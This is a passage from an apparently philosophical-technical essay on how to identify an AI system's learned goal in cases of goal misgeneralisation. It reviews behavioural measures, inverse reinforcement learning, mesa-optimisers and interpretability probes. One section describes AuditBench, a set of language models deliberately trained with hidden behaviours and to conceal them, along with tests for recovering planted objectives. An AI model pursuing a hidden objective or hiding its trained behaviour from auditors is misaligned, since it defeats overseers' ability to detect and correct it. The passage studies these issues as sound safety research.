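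Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state that red produces in a kimu's brain represents the direction with fewer snorf. On this account, the kimu running to the flag are mistaken about where it is safe. Pietroski disagrees because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. In his view, they want to see red and are competently getting what they want. His description is much closer to goal misgeneralisation, with the effect that selection favoured as the standard and the love of red as the learned goal. But Pietroski infers what the kimu want from how they would behave around the flag, not from why the mutation spread.

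## Reading a system's goal from its behaviour

Anyone who applies a definition of goal misgeneralisation has to work out what goal the system has, as Pietroski did with the kimu. The training objective and the history of selection can supply a standard for judging that goal, but a system can't competently pursue the wrong goal unless it pursues some goal. Behaviour is attractive evidence of that goal because anyone can observe how a system behaves without knowing what the designers wanted.

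### Scoring a goal by its predictions

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

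Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. There is cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To find out how strongly it is directed at the cheese, we:

1. Write the candidate goal as a utility function U, which here gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Take each average utility that a mouse could achieve, and find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness.) For this mouse, these are the policies "move towards the cheese with probability p", for every p from 0 to 1.
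3. Choose the policy from this set that best predicts the real mouse. It is the one with p = 0.8.
4. Subtract the score for random guessing from the score for that policy's predictions.

In symbols, for a system with policy π:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|D|) ) ]

D is a decision, |D| is the number of options, and Pa_D is what the system can observe when it decides. The maximum is over the policies π′ from step 2, and E_π is an average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the best prediction for the mouse scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the highest score with two options, and one that moved at random would get 0.

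We can do the same calculation for the agent that always walks right in the ten-cell corridor. To keep it short, we assume the agent makes a single choice between the two ends.

| Position of the coin | MEG for "touch the coin" | MEG for "reach cell 10" |
|---|---|---|
| Always in cell 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| In cell 1 or cell 10, equally often | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always in cell 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first row is the training situation, where the two goals predict the agent's behaviour equally well. Moving the coin separates them, and the calculation doesn't use anyone's wishes. In the bottom row, the agent gets the top score for coin-seeking even though it walks away from the coin every time. Reliable avoidance is as easy to predict as reliable pursuit, so a policy that minimises a utility scores as high as one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest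 putting a minus sign in front of the score of any policy that does worse than chance, which would give the coin −0.69.

They also prove that a system's MEG is zero for any utility that its decisions can't affect. If the mouse's moves made no difference to whether it got cheese, every policy would achieve the same average utility. The most random of those policies would move left or right with equal probability, so it would predict the mouse's moves no better than guessing.

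Unlike the agents-and-devices calculation, MEG doesn't need a prior over goals, but somebody still has to choose which variables a goal can be about. If a goal can be about the system's own actions, then any system that always responds to a given situation in the same way gets the highest possible score, for the goal of making exactly those responses. If the chosen variables leave out the one the system's goal is about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

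A high score for some other goal doesn't show that the system has misgeneralised, either. One experiment used a windy grid with a cliff along the top row, and enlarged the target from one square to four. Each policy was optimal for reaching the whole target. But as the target grew, MEG for the whole target fell, while MEG for the best-fitting utility stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the reward did.

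### Allowing for what a system can do

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may be only mildly interested in cheese, or it may be keen and have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how far a language model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

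A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

The hard part is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimated this by splitting tasks into parts. In the simplest task, a model has to choose two blocks from three, four or five and build the tallest possible tower. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its error. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If the average tower is 15 cm when built at random, 17 cm when built by the simulated builder and 16.5 cm when built by the real model, then GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

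In the first of three harder tasks, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The third added the noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues gave these tasks to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

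Most of the models scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at assembling a given set of towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its abilities allowed.

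This is an advance on equating a goal with success at a task, but it assumes that a model tries harder on the small tests than on the large task, which the results can't fully confirm. A model that was equally careless on both would get a perfect score, because its carelessness would count as a lack of ability. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. If a company has tuned a model to keep its answers short, the model may be competently pursuing brevity when it stops measuring early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their score doesn't distinguish it from a failure to pursue the goal of building the tower.

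*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also considers the problem that repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. The researchers changed an agent's surroundings without changing the task's difficulty, and the agent coped. But harder tasks and irrelevant objects that looked like goals did affect its behaviour. The study also examines the agent's internal states, which suggests that the researchers didn't think behaviour alone was enough.

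### The stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin with three variations on MacDermott's mouse:

- *No cheese.* The mouse may be looking for cheese, but the grid has none. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering about is indistinguishable from seeking cheese.
- *The stone.* A stone takes the place of the mouse. It can't move, so its random behaviour and its best behaviour are the same.
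- *The black hole.* A black hole takes the place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour again looks optimal.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This would be a good objection to a definition that only tested whether behaviour was optimal, but MEG also subtracts the score for random guessing. Every available policy achieves the same utility in all three cases, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about utilities beyond a system's influence may cover the stone, but think that the black hole depends on how we set up the model. MEG is zero for the black hole too, provided that the utility depends only on ending up inside it. They also suggest that Everitt's measure might help with such cases. It gives zero divided by zero, which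 is arguably the right answer when there is nothing to measure.

The first example still shows that a system's behaviour in one setting may not reveal its goal. A hungry mouse and one indifferent to cheese both score zero in an empty grid, but they would behave differently if we added cheese. To identify the goal, we therefore have to know what the system would do in other settings.

Their objection about *granularity* is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or just to have it. If we can describe a goal as a list of conditions, we can describe another by adding a condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two a system has. We could test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but no series of tests would exclude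 all of them.

We can sometimes tell that a system's goal has misgeneralised without knowing exactly what its goal is. The CoinRun agent's goal might be to reach the right-hand end of the level, or to reach it before time runs out. An agent with either goal would run past the coin, so both goals are wrong if the standard is getting coins.

From these problems, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. That conclusion follows, and MacDermott and colleagues say something close to it themselves. But once we have chosen a model, how well it fits is a matter of fact, just as the fit of a straight line to a set of points is settled once we have drawn the line. In the corridor with a varying coin, "reach cell 10" predicts the agent perfectly and "touch the coin" is useless, and anyone who compares those two goals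 will find the same. The conclusion does mean that no single number can express how goal-directed a system is regardless of which variables we choose, and that measurement can't decide between goals that fit equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

### Many rewards for one policy

A familiar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to work out an agent's reward function by watching it, is that different goals can fit the agent's behaviour equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this problem into two kinds.

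*Representational unidentifiability* comes from the way we write rewards down. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one that gets 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because the second list is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. This difference is as harmless as the choice between dollars and cents. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, since every action then earns the same reward.

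*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two different goals can produce the same behaviour in the agent's surroundings. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on some of the shortest routes. Moving the walls settles the question. In one arrangement, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which reveals that y is worth something and roughly how much. CoinRun's training levels had the same defect, and moving the coin was a similar remedy.

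Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will can remove this second kind completely. She first has the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the list of candidates each time, until she finds its favourite and least favourite states. She then lets it choose between staying in another state and taking a gamble that leads to its favourite state with probability q and to its least favourite otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble at q = 0.75 but not at q = 0.7, the state's value lies between 70% and 75% of the way from worst to best. She can narrow this range for every state at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 rearrangements are enough.

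This would help a native definition a great deal, since it recovers a goal without relying on anybody's wishes. Amin and Singh admit that such control over an agent's surroundings is unrealistic. A more basic limitation is that they assume the agent is optimal. If we assume that a system always does the best thing for its goal, we have to treat every apparent mistake as evidence of a different goal.

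### Bad at the right goal, or good at the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimality. They were interested in machines that infer what people want, and people are irrational in systematic ways. They therefore describe an agent by two things: a reward function R, and a *planner* p that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. We want to know p and R, but we can observe only the policy that they produce together:

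p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line. For whatever reward we like, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless. They also give three pairs that always yield the observed policy. For the corridor agent that always walks right, the pairs are:

| Planner | Reward | Resulting description |
|---|---|---|
| Walks right whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | The agent has no goal |
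| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for a step right, 0 for anything else | It wants to walk right and is perfectly rational |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for a step right, 0 for anything else | It wants not to walk right and always does the worst thing |

Rearranging the corridor won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the agent would do in every state.

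They also show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits determines the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs in the table takes only a few extra lines of program once we have the policy, so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair, so that the agent has the opposite goal and a planner that always pursues the opposite of its goal, barely lengthens the description. These results hold for any programming language in which such simple operations take little code.

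They also argue that the explanation we would find reasonable for a human is more complex than these degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, which they support by citing the great variety of human biases and disagreements about what is rational. It may not apply to a network that plays one simple game, but the formal results don't depend on the policy being human.

The reasoning about the pairs in the table, which may look like tricks, also applies to two sensible descriptions of the CoinRun agent, as a competent runner or as a coin-seeker with a fixed and mistaken idea of where coins are. If both descriptions fit its moves in every level, the same behaviour can be described as goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) or as a failure of competence (incompetent pursuit of the intended goal). Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example in which two mice compete for cheese.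 When one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, its rival may be bluffing or may just be bad at following a scent.

Shah's test of capability doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions of the CoinRun agent. A little training with coins in other places makes the agent go for coins, but that training could have either given the agent a new goal or corrected its idea of where coins are.

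Separating a system's goal from its capability therefore requires an assumption about the planner that doesn't come from the behaviour. The existing measures all include one. Langosco and colleagues' agent mixture assumes that an agent makes the best move except for random errors, so it treats a systematic error as evidence of a different goal. Everitt and colleagues assume that models try harder on small tasks. The original MEG assumes so little that it gives a goal and its exact opposite the same score. The suggested minus sign amounts to assuming that agents try to get what they want rather than avoid it.

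Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. But a normative assumption needn't refer to the designer's intentions. For example, "agents seldom work against their own goals" concerns what counts as rational and doesn't mention what anyone wanted the CoinRun agent to do. As with the choice of a link in the causal chain, the designer's intentions would matter only if she chose the assumption to get the answer she wanted.

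### Predicting a system whose goal we know

Even if we knew a system's goal and were sure it was rational, we might not be able to predict what it would do next from its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent always takes the decision it believes is best, that the observer can see both its decisions and its utility, and that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. The only unknown is the agent's *world model*, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

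In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. We then want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure is always high because of a second drug. (The example doesn't depend on whether the fixed value is high or low.) Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that agree exactly about every outcome so far:

| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds | The AI would choose |
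|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, for the original patients | 40% | 60% | B |
| First model, with blood pressure fixed | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model, with blood pressure fixed | 80% | 40% | A |

Since both models fit everything we have seen, we can't predict the AI's choice for the new patients.

Their first theorem states exactly when we can rule a decision out. In this example, 40% of the original patients had the relevant blood pressure. Patients who had it and recovered made up 40% of all cases under treatment B and 20% under treatment A. We don't know how the AI expects the other 60% of patients to respond once the drug changes their blood pressure. It might expect all of them to recover, or none. So it could expect B to succeed for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either treatment. If 90%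 of the original patients had had that blood pressure, and those who also recovered had made up 80% of all cases under B and 20% under A, the ranges would have been 80–90% and 20–30%, and we could have ruled out A.

The theorem makes precise the common-sense idea that behaviour is a better guide to familiar situations than to strange ones. It also complicates the search for learned goals. The AI might have exactly the goal its designers intended and still choose the worse treatment for the new patients, because of a belief that made no difference until the drug arrived. An observer who saw only the bad choices might infer a different goal.

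### In defence of the intentional stance

Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way of predicting what a system will do. We treat the system as a roughly rational agent, ascribe beliefs and goals to it, and work out what an agent with those beliefs and goals would do. We need not suppose that it has anything like a human mind. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us anticipate how bears will behave as the climate changes.

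Dennett's view offers a good reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Their observer already knows everything the agent would do, so she has nothing left to predict, whereas we have seen only a few walks along a corridor. If we suppose that the agent wants to reach cell 10, we can predict that it will walk left when we start it in cell 12 of a longer corridor. This prediction may be wrong, but it goes beyond the walks we saw. The three pairs in their table, however short their descriptions, are useless for prediction, because we would need to know the agent's policy in cell 12 before we could write any of them down.

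The reversed version of a sensible pair is harder to dismiss. An agent that wants to avoid cell 10 but always does the opposite of what it wants will also walk left from cell 12. A defender of Dennett can reply that the two pairs are different notations for the same prediction, much as 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. Dennett's intentional stance treats systems as rational, which fixes the choice of notation.

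The hypothesis that the agent seeks the coin but has a false belief about where it is is a more serious rival, since someone might well have held it before the test. If the agent mistakenly takes the wall as a sign of the coin, it should head for the wall, but Langosco and colleagues' further experiments favoured "move right" over "go to the wall". We could keep the coin-seeking hypothesis by attributing a different false belief to the agent, that coins are always further to the right, which it keeps even when a coin is in plain view behind it. It would then behave exactly like an agent that just wants to move right. The intentional stance gives us no way to decide between these two descriptions. Dennett's defender would say that they don't really differ, because a belief about coins that the sight of a coin never changes is hardly a belief about coins at all.

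This is a problem for anyone who wants to define goal misgeneralisation, because when two ascriptions predict equally well in every possible situation, there is no fact about whether the system's goal or its competence is at fault. Rajcic and Søgaard emphasise that, on the stance, several interpretations can be equally valid if they all predict successfully. But perfect ties between sensible interpretations are probably rare, and another experiment would break many apparent ties. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's "true" goals may be the ones that still predict its behaviour after a distribution shift, while spurious goals predict it only in the original conditions. By that test, "get the coin" was a spurious goal for the CoinRun agent.

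A goal in this sense depends on what the system would do across many situations, including ones it will never meet. Those are facts about the trained system, so even a strict native definition could use the stance to identify the learned goal, provided we accept the stance's assumption that the system is roughly rational. The stance can't provide a standard for judging that goal in the same way, because a system mostly achieves the goal that best predicts its behaviour.

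Some people will think that the stance attributes goals too readily. Imagine two corridor agents that make the same move as each other in every situation. One looks up its moves in an enormous stored list, and the other works out a route to cell 10 each time. By Dennett's test they have the same goal. Anyone who thinks that only the second agent really has a goal must be relying on a difference in their internal workings that nobody could detect by observing their behaviour.

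## Reading a system's goal from its internal workings

Under the best-known structural definition of a learned goal, the corridor agent that works out its route could have a goal, but the one that looks up its moves in a stored list couldn't. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective that it represents explicitly. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer searched for a way to do this and the cap does no searching itself.

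### Search with a stored objective

Training searches through possible settings of a network's connections, and it may produce a network that also searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and the objective that guides its search its *mesa-objective*. A mesa-optimiser is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not everywhere else. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it later meets blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the doors or to the red objects.

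This account takes the learned goal from the network and the standard from its training, so it leads to a wide native definition. The standard has all the difficulties of the training objective. The account adds a way to identify the learned goal, which is whatever objective the network's search uses.

The flight-booking assistant chooses flights by its stored weights, so it fits the definition of an optimiser. Its choices in training didn't reveal that those weights differed from Alice's, but anyone who opened the program could read them and would know, before it booked a bad flight, that it would choose differently from her.

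Examining a system's internal workings could also separate its goal from its competence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers agents that plan using two learned parts, one that predicts the results of actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions would normally make such an agent generalise better. But if the scoring part is biased, better predictions could make the agent's behaviour worse, because it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. If the CoinRun agent had these two parts, we could check whether the scoring part gave high scores to coins or to the end of the level.

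Many trained networks don't divide neatly into an explicit objective and a search process that maximises it. The CoinRun network, for example, may choose its moves without any search. Hubinger and colleagues treat humans as optimisers that evolution produced, yet the brain probably has no part that stores an explicit objective for the rest to maximise. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

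Langosco and colleagues chose the term "goal misgeneralisation" partly to avoid depending on a notion of optimisation. Shah and colleagues also dropped the structural assumptions, and their definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally. The definition can therefore include a network that merely reacts, but the goal can be inferred only from behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* takes a middle position. Its "internally-represented goals" include learned scoring components and any representations that implicitly play a similar role.

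### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for such representations in a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues placed it anywhere in the maze, and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner.

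The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, so the agent seemed to be drawn to cheese that looked close. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

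About halfway through the network, its *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing a picture) form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers looked through them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's moves mostly through the location of the cheese.

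The researchers then set one activation in a single channel to +5.5; that stage of the network has 32,768 activations in total. The agent often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Putting real cheese there drew the agent more reliably, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

This is strong evidence that the channels influence the agent, but it is less clear that they represent a goal. If we tell a hungry person that the cheese has moved to another room, she will go there because we have changed her belief about where the cheese is, not her desire for it. The edit to the channel looks similar. The edited agent sometimes ignored the new location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, which is what we would expect if the edit only changed where the network registered cheese.

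Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. The researchers subtracted the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Removing this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese. Adding an extra copy didn't make the agent any more likely to go for it. Whatever makes the agent go to the places these channels mark is probably somewhere else in the network.

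### Beliefs about a goal square

Believing that the cheese is in the corner and wanting it to be there are different *propositional attitudes* with the same content. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed *propositional interpretability*, a programme that aims to read such attitudes from an AI system's internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this approach to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The researchers gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to reach the goal square one move at a time.

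They trained *probes*, small programs that try to predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted the contents of each square of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time, and its best guess at the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average, even on a 15-by-15 grid. On grids where this probe was 75.7% accurate, a simpler, linear probe was only 39.1% accurate. The researchers infer that the model stores the map in a complicated form, though the more powerful probe may also be computing part of the map itself.

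The decoded maps helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were correct on the decoded one. Some of these may be correct by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Still, this suggests the model often pursued the goal competently using an imprecise map. We would need this kind of evidence to distinguish an agent that seeks the coin but is mistaken about where it is from one whose goal is just to move right.

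A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about the problem, compared with 42% before and 25% for guessing. It predicted longer sequences better from the activations before reasoning than from those after it, getting the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about a plan.

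However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different square. Doing this in one layer, at the positions the probes had read, had no effect on the model's moves. The replacement affected the moves only when it covered every layer at once, either where the prompt described the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result gives little evidence of which internal state guides its moves. The researchers leave open whether the information the probes found affects the model's moves.

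### Detecting goal-directedness without naming the goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had earlier tried to detect whether a system is goal-directed at all. Their idea was that rewards available in only a few situations favour policies that plan ahead. They therefore compared how likely a policy π would be if it had been made to suit a *sparse* reward function of this kind or a *dense* one, which gives rewards almost everywhere:

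G(π) = P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense)

In practice, a classifier estimates the probability that a policy came from the sparse group. If the estimate is 0.8 and the two groups are the same size, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

For language models, they used training errors instead of rewards. They tuned copies of Meta's Llama 2 on maths problems, scoring either every token, meaning a word or word fragment, in a text (dense training) or one chosen at random (sparse training). A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations. When tested on models tuned on different maths problems, it gave the highest sparseness scores to those trained on one token per text, lower scores to those trained on ten, and the lowest to those trained on all of them. It identified the densely trained models with over 70% accuracy.

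The classifier clearly detected something that carried over between datasets, but it may not have been goal-directedness. It may have detected how heavily training had changed each model, since a model scored on one fragment per text receives much less feedback than one scored on every fragment. Even if it did detect goal-directedness, it can't distinguish an agent whose goal is to collect coins from one whose goal is to reach the end of a level.

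Rajcic and Søgaard, who also criticised behavioural measures, object that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's connection weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in networks.

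That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. They acknowledge that the probes' limitations may explain the result. The probes saw only the raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifier used the activations a network produces when it runs. Two networks can do the same thing but have different weights because their internal units are in a different order. The experiment does show that we can't expect to find a goal by looking for the same pattern of weights in every network.

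### Objectives that researchers planted

More recent work tests whether an investigator can discover what researchers have deliberately trained into a language model. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them, along with an AI agent that investigates them using different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only used the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent.

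So far, questioning a model seems to be a better way to find hidden behaviour than looking inside it. This is a finding about current tools, and it doesn't show whether a goal is a pattern of behaviour or an internal state.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that makes it harder to guess from a model's behaviour what extra training has taught it. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into a written description from which it can approximately reconstruct them. The researchers apply it to the differences between a model's activations before and after the extra training, which in some cases has taught the model a secret word. The prompts neither mention the word nor elicit the trained behaviour, so any clue must come from the activations. For comparison, an AI agent that can't see the activations can send up to five prompts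 to each version of the model.

A method that passes this test has found a trace of the training that is present even when nothing prompts the trained behaviour. But passing means recovering the objective that the researchers chose, which may not be the goal that the model learned. If we graded a method on the CoinRun agent in the same way, the answer "get the coin" would receive full marks because it was the training objective, even though it misses the misgeneralisation. To grade "move right" as correct, we would need another way to know the agent's goal.

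### What an internal goal has to do

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes goals from other internal states. Goals control rational behaviour, whereas a habit may not be rational and a desire may not affect behaviour at all. Goals are also *compositional*, meaning that they combine systematically with other goals and with knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will lengthen her practice runs gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

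Abel and Ho don't claim that these properties are necessary and sufficient for having a goal. But together with the experiments, they suggest four conditions for an internal state to count as the learned goal in a case of misgeneralisation:

- *It guides action.* Changing the state changes what the system does, in a way that fits the goal.
- *It combines with new knowledge.* When the system learns that the old route is blocked, the same state leads it to take a different one.
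- *It persists across situations.* The state is still there, and still has its effect, after the distribution shift.
- *It has content in the new situations.* Something settles what the state is directed at there, and not only in training.

| Internal state | Guides action | Combines with new knowledge | Persists across situations | Has content in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese channels in the maze network | Yes, partly | Partly, as the agent finds its way through unfamiliar mazes | They track cheese in new places, but don't always decide the route | Unsettled |
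| Location of the goal square in GPT-OSS-20B | Not shown | Not shown for the internal state | Across grid sizes, but less clearly after reasoning | The prompt says which square is the goal |
| Signs of sparse training in Llama 2 | Not shown | Not shown | Across two sets of maths problems | None, as they don't identify a goal |

A successful probe is not enough to show that a network uses a piece of information. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) separates information that is easy to reconstruct, information that an added component can extract, and information that the network itself uses. It tests for use by passing a reduced version of the activations through the rest of the real network and checking whether the predictions stay the same. The maze experiments provide similar evidence of use, because the altered activations went through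 the rest of the network and changed the agent's moves.

The second condition is harder to test. Psychologists sometimes test it by *reward devaluation*, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. For example, a rat learns where to find water in a maze, and then the experimenters move it. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it had a goal and not just a habit. By this test, the maze agent that goes past the cheese to where it used to be has only a habit, although researchers describe it as competently pursuing the wrong goal.

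However, moving the cheese tests only whether the agent's goal is to reach the cheese. If its goal is to reach the corner, we would expect it to stay on course. To test for that goal, we would have to block the way to the corner and see whether the agent tries to find another route. It does find its way towards the corner in mazes it has never seen, so it must be doing more than repeating a fixed list of moves. But the devaluation test, like a probe, requires someone to propose a goal first.

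Combining two goals is also different from combining their effects on behaviour. Mini and colleagues found a vector that drew the agent to the top-right corner. When they added it while subtracting the cheese vector, they got both effects. Abel and Ho show why such a result may not amount to combining goals. A rat on its way to a big cheese might detour to one side for a small blue cheese, or to the other side for a small pink one. Averaging the two paths could send it straight to the big cheese without either small one, whereas a rat that had combined the goals would collect all three.

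We also shouldn't expect to find every goal stored as a table of rewards. Rewards that differ only in scale can express the same goal, and Abel and Ho compare them to differently worded sentences with the same meaning. They also report a theorem that, for any finite environment of a standard kind, there are ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward depending only on the current situation can express.

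Suppose an agent paints two rooms, one after the other, and its goal is to make them the same colour. In each room it gets a reward that depends only on the room and the colour it chooses there. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ those in the second. For matching rooms always to score higher, r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂ must both be greater than r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂. This is impossible, because the first two totals add up to the same amount as the last two. An agent could still have this goal without storing any such rewards, and a search of its network for them would then find nothing.

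### What a channel means outside training

Even a state that guides action needs an interpretation. Suppose we put a yellow gem in the cheese maze, and the cheese channels become active at the gem's location. We could say the network has mistaken the gem for cheese, or that the channels were tracking yellow things all along. The cheese in training was yellow, so the training history fits both descriptions, as it did with the frog and the fly.

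We could test the channels with many more objects and list everything that activates them. The list would show how the channels respond, but not which responses are mistakes. A probe can't identify the mistakes either, because it can only use the labels that researchers gave it. A probe trained to distinguish "goal" from "wall" will still output those labels in situations where the researchers themselves wouldn't know which was right.

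Rajcic and Søgaard think a system's internal workings may not be enough to determine its goal. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, the mouse's goal depends partly on what is in its environment, so two identical networks could have different goals if one had learned among cheeses and the other among yellow gems. A strict native definition couldn't allow for this difference, because both networks would count as pursuing whatever their channels respond to. It is then hard to see how either could ever pursue the wrong thing.

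## Whether a system can fail by its own goal

A strict native definition faces a dilemma because it has to use the system's own goal as the standard. If the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the end of the level, it did not fail by that standard. If its goal was to get the coin, it did fail, but the fault lies in its beliefs, perception or planning. That would be a failure of capability, though a narrower one than a complete breakdown.

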